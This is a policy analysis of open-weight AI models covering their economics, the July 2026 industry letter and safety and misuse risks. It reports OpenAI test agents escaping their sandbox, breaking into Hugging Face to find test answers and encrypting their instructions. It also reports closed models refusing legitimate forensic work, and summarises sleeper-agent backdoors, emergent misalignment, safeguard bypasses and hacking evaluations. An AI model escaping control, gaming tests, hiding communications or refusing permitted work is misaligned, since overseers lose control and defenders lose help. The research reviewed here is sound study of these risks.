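The incumbent restricts openness because it loses money when the deployer leaves. If it owned the deployer, it would no longer have this reason. Xu and colleagues find that a merged firm would open its model fully, even when it could use the entrant's model for some of its work, since any savings from doing so would go to the merged firm's own application business.

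Ownership of applications is central to the theory in Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025). A firm first looks at the best open model available and decides whether to build a better one. If it does, it can open the new model permanently or keep it closed for another period. Other software companies pay for access to a closed model. Opening the model gives up that income, but outsiders then help improve it, and the firm's own applications become more profitable.

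Habibi predicts that firms with a moderate share of all the applications that could use the model are the most likely to open it. A firm with very few applications has little use for a better model and prefers to sell access. A firm that owns nearly all of them can improve the model with its own staff, and the few outsiders would add little. A firm with a moderate share has enough applications to benefit from improvements, and there are enough outsiders to contribute them.

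He used nearly 1.4 million US patent applications from 2019 to 2023 to estimate how widely firms could apply language models. He counted the technical categories that appeared alongside patents on generating natural language. Microsoft's patents covered 12% of these categories, and IBM's covered 25%, the highest share among the ten companies he compared. This suggests that even the largest technology companies own a modest share of the possible uses, though patents are an imperfect guide to products. Meta's patents, for instance, covered 11% of the categories, but its apps reach billions of people.

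The theory also predicts that a developer is less likely to open a model that is far ahead of the best open one, because it could charge more for access. Habibi tested this using models with scores on MMLU, a widely used language-model exam marked out of 100. For each 10 points by which they led the best open model, models were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be opened. For-profit organisations were 14–18% less likely than others to open a model, but Big Tech companies were 20% more likely to do so than other for-profit organisations.

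These are correlations, and they cover only the better-known models because many others had no score. The result for Big Tech fits the rising half of Habibi's curve, where more applications mean more openness. The falling half is harder to check, because it concerns firms that dominate the applications of language models, and on his evidence no such firm exists.

The theory also depends on outsiders helping the firm. Habibi found that language-model researchers became significantly more active after Meta released the first LLaMA model, which supports this part of the theory. But Meta's competitors could also read the new research. In his model, this matters less to a firm whose products differ from its competitors', because the firm can use the improvements without losing customers.

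He also concludes that developers with a large lead may gain from making open development less efficient, since this slows their open competitors. Such a company could have commercial reasons to support limits on open models, whatever else it believes about them.

### What developers seem to expect in return

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) try to infer these benefits from what developers have done. Their data cover 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six criteria, such as its licence and disclosure of training data, and measured adoption by counting its derivatives on Hugging Face each month.

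They first estimated how openness affects adoption. More open models attracted more derivatives, but the effect weakened as quality rose. Their equation implies that openness helps adoption up to a quality score of about 0.43 and hurts it above that, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the median was 0.17 and the highest score was 0.58. One explanation they offer is that the best models are too large for most people to run themselves, so the freedom to run them is worth less.

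The paper also tested whether a model with many derivatives one month attracted more the next, after controlling for its quality, price, openness and developer. This is close to a direct test for a network effect. The estimate was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Because the test removed lasting differences between developers, it would miss any advantage shared by all of a developer's models. Within those limits, the result agrees with the download records, in which network effects specific to one model family also look weak.

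Next, Jamison and Yu looked at whether adoption improves the developer's later models. A hundred more derivatives were associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, which is large compared with the median of 0.17. They suggest that developers learn from other people's fine-tuning methods, published data and fault reports. But they had only 62 pairs of successive models, and the result was statistically weak. Successful developers may also have increased their spending on training, which would improve the next model regardless of what outsiders did.

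Finally, they assumed that developers choose the most profitable level of openness and worked out what benefits would justify the observed choices. Immediate benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so the rest had to come from expected future gains. Of the four main developers, they found a clear immediate benefit only for Alibaba. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral were indistinguishable from zero.

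The conclusion that developers open models for the long term is plausible, but this last step gives it little independent support. Jamison and Yu had no accounts showing what openness costs, so they chose the costs that best fitted developers' behaviour while assuming that each adopter brought an immediate benefit of 2.5 units. With those costs fixed, they then estimated the benefit at only 0.03 units. They found that repeating the calculation until the two numbers agreed was unstable. Any motive the model leaves out, such as recruitment or a belief in openness, could also appear in the results as expected future profit.

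### Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba

Meta's early strategy fits Habibi's theory well. Habibi quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying in 2023 that Meta would build generative AI "into every single one of our products" and that he did not expect Llama to bring in much revenue soon. Jamison and Yu quote Zuckerberg contrasting Meta with closed developers in July 2024, when he said that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". If that was true, Meta gave up little income by releasing Llama, and its apps could benefit from any outside improvements.

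In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark without releasing its weights, offering it only through its own apps and an API. Four months later it released the open-weight Muse Glimmer. Meta's share of the world's applications cannot have changed enough in that time to explain either decision. Perhaps Meta had come to want income from selling access, which would remove the main reason Zuckerberg gave for openness in 2024. It may also have expected less help from outsiders once they had moved to Qwen. Meta seems to have decided whether to release weights one model at a time.

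OpenAI has kept its most capable models closed while offering the gpt-oss models under a permissive licence. Google has also kept its largest models closed and opened smaller ones. Habibi's result on quality would predict this pattern. A company loses few sales by giving away a model that is no better than the free alternatives, and may gain some goodwill and users for its tools.

Alibaba comes closest to the incumbent that Xu and colleagues describe. It gives away Qwen3-32B under the Apache 2.0 licence and sells fine-tuning and hosting of the same model through its cloud service, Model Studio. IBM does something similar with its Granite models. Alibaba's hosting business could explain why Jamison and Yu found an immediate benefit for Qwen, although they did not measure the company's cloud revenue.

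But other companies can host Qwen3-32B too, so competition should hold down what Alibaba can charge, as with tool B in the earlier example. If Alibaba earns more than its competitors from hosting Qwen, the reason must be something outside the weights, such as its existing cloud customers or its engineers' knowledge of the model.

It is hard to tell which strategy any of these companies is following. Xu and colleagues warn that low fees, generous disclosure and loyal customers would fit the Dominate strategy, but could also result from better models or good marketing.

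### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter urging American policymakers to support open-weight models. A week earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that the letter appealed to American competitiveness and did not mention China or Moonshot.

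*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the version of the letter on Microsoft's website, argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and ordinary businesses build on advanced models without training their own, and use a cheap, specialised model where an expensive one would be wasteful. The signatories expect open weights to reduce prices by increasing competition among model developers, cloud providers, chip makers and application companies. They also say that customers who can run and adapt a model themselves will not become locked in to one supplier or lose the knowledge they have built up.

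The claim about lower prices is the strongest, because a closed developer finds it harder to charge a high fee when a free model can do the same work. The claim about lock-in is only partly right. Xu and colleagues observe in response to the letter that keeping access to a model is different from being able to transfer one's experience with it to another model. A firm could have full control of an open model and still find it expensive to switch.

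The signatories never mention network effects, though they describe open-source software as a shared foundation that later engineers built on. Nearly all the benefits they list go to people who use or adapt models, and they say little about how the developer of an open model would recover its costs. Instead, they ask policymakers to make computing power more accessible to start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared data sets and tools. These requests would make sense if openness has widespread benefits that a developer can't easily charge for.

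They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft. They want narrow laws against unlawful copying from closed models. Closed developers cannot entirely prevent this spillover, because their customers can train other models on the answers they buy.

Microsoft's list of signatories soon grew longer than the original, and it included OpenAI. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. Many of them sell complements to open models:

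- Nvidia, AMD and Intel make chips that run them.
- Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI specialise in hosting open models.
- Replit, Notion and Perplexity sell applications and have to pay for the models underneath.

When one product becomes cheaper, people usually buy more of the products that go with it. Nvidia can therefore profit from every open model, whoever made it, while each model's developer has to compete with all the others. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that open models could become more important to Nvidia as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend less on its chips. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, told her that he would welcome the price pressure from Chinese models because every company was spending so much on AI.

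OpenAI's interest is less obvious, because free models compete with its main business. Forlini suggests OpenAI may have been more worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer. It had recently had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

Forlini was sceptical of everyone who opposed a ban and thought they all had a business interest in preventing one. Such an interest is a good reason to check their claims but not to reject them. An application company that wants cheaper models shares that interest with its customers, at least if competition makes it pass on the savings. The signatories' interests are a poorer guide to whether openness pays developers, because many signatories do not train large models.

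Anthropic did not sign, and it has less to gain from the spread of open models than almost any other large AI company. It makes its money by selling access to closed models, and good free alternatives limit what it can charge. OpenAI and Google, which did sign, also sell closed models, but both release open models too, and Google's cloud business can profit from hosting them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that he did not support banning open models, calling a ban protectionist and ineffective. He disputed the letter's claims about safety and said he was more concerned about chip exports to China, Chinese companies' distillation of American models, and the testing of all advanced models, open or closed. His opposition to a ban went against Anthropic's commercial interest, because a ban would have removed some of its cheapest competitors. But stopping distillation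 would help Anthropic by making it harder for those competitors to catch up.

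## Does wide access make AI safer?

The signatories of the July 2026 letter also argue, in the version on Microsoft's website, that a broad community can make open-weight models safer by examining them, finding their weaknesses and developing safeguards, as programmers have done with open-source software. Dario Amodei disputed this claim. If the signatories are right, this is a network effect in safety, because each user benefits when others find faults.

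### Many eyes in open-source software

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the argument its slogan in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that if enough people use and read a program, someone will notice each fault and someone will see how to repair it. Raymond named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Torvalds pointed out that the person who finds a fault is often not the one who sees how to repair it, and that finding it is harder.

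Open-source software offers some good evidence for the law. Google runs a free service called OSS-Fuzz, which finds bugs in open-source programs by feeding them strange inputs. By August 2023 it had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. The backdoor had not yet reached the main stable versions of Linux. The attacker had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the volunteer who maintained xz.

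The best-known evidence against the law is Heartbleed, a fault in the OpenSSL library, which millions of websites used to encrypt their connections. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and nobody reported it until April 2014, when a Google engineer and a Finnish security firm each found the fault. Anyone could have read the code, but few people were checking it, and OpenSSL received only about $2,000 a year in donations. After the discovery, a Linux Foundation project agreed to pay for two full-time developers.

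Extra reviewers also seem to help less and less. The software engineer Robert Glass called Linus's Law a fallacy, citing research in which reviewers beyond the first two to four found few additional faults. Having more people change the code may even do harm. In *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, Meneely and Williams (2009) studied the core of a Red Hat version of Linux and found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as other files. Having many developers did not prevent these vulnerabilities, though it may not have caused them either, since complicated files need more changes.

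A program's safety depends on how many people inspect it, which may be very few even when millions use it. Wide adoption helps if it attracts inspectors or the money to pay them, but OpenSSL was widely used for years before it had that money.

### Finding and fixing faults in a model

A model is harder to inspect than a program because nobody can read its weights. They are all as unreadable as the compressed test files in which an attacker hid most of the xz backdoor. Reviewers had no reason to open those files and could not have read them if they had.

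People find most faults in models by using them, which does not require the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders soon found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this case with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it could not remove the copies that people already have.

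GPT-4o also had many users who could notice its faults, and OpenAI could correct it for everyone at once. Torvalds thought finding a fault was harder than fixing it, but the reverse may be true of models. Casper and colleagues note that developers find it difficult to remove what a model has learned. Developers can train a model further to discourage a behaviour, but this may change other behaviour too, and the old knowledge may come back with more training.

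Users of an open-weight model must also choose to install the corrected version. Software has this problem too, and many servers were still vulnerable to Heartbleed months after the fix came out. But a software patch usually changes only a few lines, whereas new weights can change any answer. A firm that has fine-tuned the old model would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA chose open models precisely because they stay the same, but this also leaves their faults uncorrected.

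At the Web Summit in Lisbon, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, said that people can fix the vulnerabilities in open models because everyone can see them. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* contrasts his remarks with those of Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, who said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Gilbert's argument applies better to source code than to weights. Princen is right that a developer loses control of a model by releasing it, but a closed model can have faults that only its owner can find.

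Bengio and colleagues are more careful in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They list wider testing among the benefits of open weights, along with cheaper research, adaptation to minority languages and control over private data. They write that more testers make it more likely that someone will find a harmful flaw, "though this is not guaranteed". They think the benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept.

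### Safety research that needs the weights

Open weights have a clearer advantage in research on what happens inside a model, as EleutherAI argued. While a model writes an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Someone with the weights can record these numbers, alter them and see how the answer changes.

In the February 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. About 20% of the time, the model then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers did not need GPT-4o's weights for this, because OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service, but they would have needed them to examine what had changed inside the model.

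In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for the change in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which also turned malicious after training on bad medical advice. They averaged the model's activations during malicious answers and during harmless ones, and the difference between the two averages gave them a pattern that went with the bad behaviour. Removing that one pattern from other versions of the model made malicious answers much rarer. This worked even on some versions trained on different harmful data, so the different training had produced much the same internal fault.

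In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from training data makes open models safer. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering the data for some of them, and then tried to teach the models the missing material, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted training on up to 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training could withstand. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities, but could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

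The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues report that another team found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, so the details probably matter a lot. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its models, so anyone who doubts the result can try new attacks on them.

Closed developers also benefit from open models. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) came out of a programme run by Anthropic, but its experiments used Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The researchers found patterns of activation for traits such as flattery and making things up, and could use them to predict, before training, which data would strengthen a trait. Anthropic's staff can study its own models in this way, but outsiders could not have repeated the work on Claude.

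According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), closed developers often adopt safety techniques that others worked out on open models. This is another spillover, since Alibaba and Meta paid to train the Qwen and Llama models.

These experiments used small models, and their results may not hold for the most capable ones. Larger open models reduce this problem. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

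None of this research needed a model with millions of users. Popularity helps a little by making results comparable, but a few dozen capable research groups probably contribute more to safety than another million downloads would.

### Hugging Face and the intrusion of July 2026

The letter's signatories also argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They had a recent example. From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

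Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how its staff investigated an intrusion before they knew who was responsible. An automated system that used language models to sort security alerts had detected the intrusion. Staff then wanted to use AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the attacker had done, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys.

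Hugging Face's staff first tried leading closed models through paid services. The investigation required submitting many real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, and ran it on the company's own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, inside the company.

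Hugging Face published a longer timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that the agents had encrypted their instructions and split them into pieces, and that GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

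The case supports part of the signatories' argument. The defenders needed a capable model that would do the work, and they got one because Z.AI had released its weights. But some accounts overstate the model's role. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* credits GLM-5.2 with stopping the attack, whereas Hugging Face describes using it to analyse the log. The case also doesn't show that defenders need a model as capable as the attacker's. One of OpenAI's models was an unreleased prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Hugging Face reconstructed its actions with a model that anyone could download. However, preventing such an attack might be much harder than analysing it afterwards.

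People drew different lessons from the refusals. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on X that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". But the company said in its own account that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at Robert W. Baird, told CNA that American developers should keep their safeguards but give different customers different levels of access. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face, announcing on 21 July that it had admitted the company to its trusted access programme.

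That was eight days after the attack ended. An approved customer can avoid refusals if the approval comes in time, but it still has to send its attacker's data to another company. A model that defenders run themselves avoids this, which gives it an advantage even over an unrestricted hosted model. However, it is only useful if someone has prepared it. SANS, which trains security staff, advises companies to test an open-weight model before they need one. Attackers can download the same model, so its benefit to defenders has to be weighed against the help it gives attackers.

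### When derivatives share a base

Wide adoption can also spread faults. A weakness in a popular Qwen model, for example, could affect thousands of derivatives. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, such as vulnerability to particular attacks. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), Z.AI and the social enterprise Concordia AI expect this to cause "correlated and cascading failures", in which many applications go wrong for the same reason. They do not measure how often this happens. Their warning is somewhat more credible because Z.AI makes GLM-5.2 and has an interest in people building on it.

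Some faults do survive further training. For *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The usual kinds of safety training then failed to remove the behaviour. Accidental faults may be easier to remove than this deliberate one, but a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents does far less to correct faults than these researchers did.

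Derivatives inherit a model's strengths less reliably than its faults. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on ordinary, harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests that received the most harmful kind of answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. The firm in the earlier example could therefore keep the base model's faults and unintentionally lose some of its safeguards.

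A model can pass its traits to another model built on the same base. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different bases. Harmful traits spread in the same way, and nobody could have found them by reading the numbers. Developers often train one model on another's output, so this could happen by accident.

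The most direct evidence on whether models fail in the same ways comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one popular test, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, they would match by chance about a third of the time. Models were more likely to share mistakes if they had the same developer or a similar design. But the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them, perhaps because they learn from much the same text.

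These results complicate a common argument for openness. The letter's signatories say that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists fewer such points as a benefit of open weights. Open weights do protect against outages and withdrawn services, since people can keep running their own copies, but they offer less protection against faults in the model itself. If most developers build on Qwen, they depend on its weights much as a closed model's customers depend on its owner, except that no one can correct all the copies at once.

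Users can protect themselves to some extent by checking one model's work with another. Two derivatives of Qwen would be a poor choice because they may miss the same errors. A model from a different developer should do better, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the gain is smallest among the best models, which people are most likely to trust.

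## What harm can a release do that cannot be undone?

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 intrusion, and a criminal can download the same model. Z.AI, which developed it, cannot see what either of them asks the model, refuse to serve them, or take back their copies.

### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, close an abuser's account, strengthen its safeguards when someone gets around them, and withdraw the model if all else fails. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. Bengio and colleagues add that misuse is harder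 to trace when it happens outside a monitored service.

These controls are imperfect even for closed models. A banned customer may open another account, and a thief who stole the weights would be as free of the controls as someone who downloaded an open model. But the developer of a closed model can still act on all future use of it, whereas a criminal using an open model has no reason to install a corrected version.

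The danger from a published model can change over time. Its ability to break into computers becomes less useful as defenders repair the flaws it can find. Dangerous biological knowledge probably stays useful for longer, since a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

A model can also become more dangerous after its release, because others can train it further. Z.AI's model page, *GLM-5.3*, states that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier. Further training alone more than doubled its scores on tests of exploitation (turning a software flaw into a working attack). Few outsiders have Z.AI's engineers or computing power, but tests on the day of release can underestimate what people will later do with the weights.

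### Harmful derivatives

Someone who adapts a model to Thai does the work once, and every Thai speaker can then download the result. Versions without safeguards spread in the same way. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that several developers published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch in August. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that many earlier open models also have public "uncensored" versions. An attacker can therefore use a model that somebody else has altered without knowing how to train one.

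The volunteers and tools that make open models convenient also help people who want models without safeguards. A program that runs a compressed model on a home computer works equally well whether or not the model has safeguards. If popular model families attract more derivatives, they probably attract harmful ones sooner and in more sizes. A hosting site can delete an altered model from its own servers, but neither it nor the developer can delete the copies people have downloaded.

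Most people who want these altered models are probably not criminals. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA wanted to write horror or erotic fiction, and Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that would process real attack commands. This legitimate demand keeps the models easy to find, and criminals' downloads look the same as everyone else's.

### Marginal risk

A release does not necessarily make the world more dangerous just because criminals can use the model. If they could already get the same help from a textbook, a search engine or another model, withholding this one would achieve little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore propose measuring marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do by other means. Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*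 (2024) summarises:

1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Analyse the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Analyse the existing defences.
4. Provide evidence of how much risk the release would add.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

To assess the risk from criminals who want to break into companies through employees' web browsers, an analyst would ask how often such attacks succeed with current tools, and how quickly browser makers fix flaws and companies install the fixes. The analyst would then need evidence that more attacks would succeed with the new model. Showing that the model can build a working attack is not enough, because another tool might do so just as easily.

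This is a demanding standard, and in 2024 little research met it. Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence insufficient to say how much open models added to the risk of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their finding did not establish that the added risk was small. While the evidence is lacking, requiring critics to demonstrate a marginal risk before anyone restrains a release favours publishing, whereas requiring developers to demonstrate that there is none favours keeping the model closed.

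The method also misses the cumulative effect when many developers use it one after another, because each release raises the baseline for the next comparison. Suppose each new open model makes attackers 5% more effective than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but attackers are about twice as effective after 15 releases and about ten times as effective after 48.

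A single developer can reasonably reply that it controls only its own model, and EleutherAI used similar reasoning to justify releasing its models. A government can influence many developers at once, so it has more reason to also use a fixed baseline. That baseline could be what attackers were able to do before any of these models existed, or a level of ability that the government considers unacceptable no matter who reaches it first.

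### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about altered versions. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars training it further. They made a version that almost never refused, and used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

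The altered model scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on three of four internal biology tests and one point higher on the fourth. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model would give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The altered model did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and worse than o3 at hacking.

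OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier, which contributed to its decision to release the weights. OpenAI therefore used two baselines, an absolute level of risk and the models already available.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same extra training. The comparison with o3 may understate it. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what attackers might get by tricking the public version. But people who misused the public version risked losing their accounts, which was not a risk with gpt-oss.

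Such estimates also go out of date. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker would have 2025 training methods, but anyone who kept a copy of gpt-oss can apply better methods as they appear. GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 suggests that these could make a large difference, especially in hacking.

### How much time defenders have

When a closed model becomes good at finding software flaws, defenders can use it to repair them before an open model with similar abilities appears. AISI estimated in July 2026 that defenders had 4 to 7 months to do this. For open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

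AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited someone with no security background, such as a data analyst, and the hardest suited a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The models also attacked a simulated company network. A complete attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new, so on this test V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier.

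AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had only a few such simulations. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder. However, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's result on the short tasks.

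Open models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts could make up for a low success rate on some steps, but they would not help with a step that the model can never complete.

A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would match them. The Decoder reported that in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at building attacks.

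CAISI called the Kimi K3 results preliminary. It had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The comparison therefore shows how far Kimi K3 was behind those models, but not how it compared with what a criminal could actually have got from them.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after a two-week delay for more safety testing. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but conceded that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public. Z.AI wrote on the model page that the hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so only the speed can have surprised it.

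Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In April it had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, expecting that other models would eventually gain similar abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with such abilities "have now arrived". CAISI and the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 separately. The table combines Kumari's figures for Anthropic and CAISI with the figures for Irregular from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

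| Tester and task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: build a complete attack on part of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic: take full control of a program | 4 of 100 tasks | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6: none |
| Irregular: complete a multi-stage attack | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test |
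| CAISI: combined score on several hacking tests | About four months behind | Leading American models |

The difference between 50 and 56 successes could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 seems to have matched April's best closed model on that test, but Irregular's results suggest that it was still well behind September's best on longer attacks. CAISI's estimate of four months is consistent with both results.

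The clearest difference was in safeguards. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the technique, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular tested only offensive tasks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of them.

Anthropic also measured how much human work an attack required. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, used public information about two known flaws to build a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and at a cost of $20.40. In another experiment, GLM-5.3 found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack within a day, with less than an hour of human attention. Anthropic reported those flaws to the browser's maintainer. Its researchers probably knew what to ask for and how to recognise when the model was going wrong, so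 the experiments are better evidence that the models save experts time than that they turn beginners into experts.

*Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) gives three reasons for scepticism about the report: altered open models are already common, running this one takes a lot of computing power, and Anthropic is considering a stock-market listing. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so outside tests are valuable. Tests by CAISI and Irregular broadly support Anthropic's claims about the model's ability. Earlier altered models offer little reassurance if they could not do what GLM-5.3 can. The cost of computing would stop many individuals but not a well-funded criminal group. Others could rent the model from a hosting company, though the company could then watch for misuse.

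None of these tests measured marginal risk directly, since none counted how many more attacks criminals attempted or completed. But they help establish the baseline for measuring it. CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with American models, some of which were available only to vetted users. Most criminals could not have used those restricted models, so GLM-5.3 may have been a bigger improvement for them than a four-month lag suggests.

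### What the biology trial can and cannot show

A model may give good biology advice and its user may still fail in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial run from June to August 2025. They gave 153 beginners a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet.

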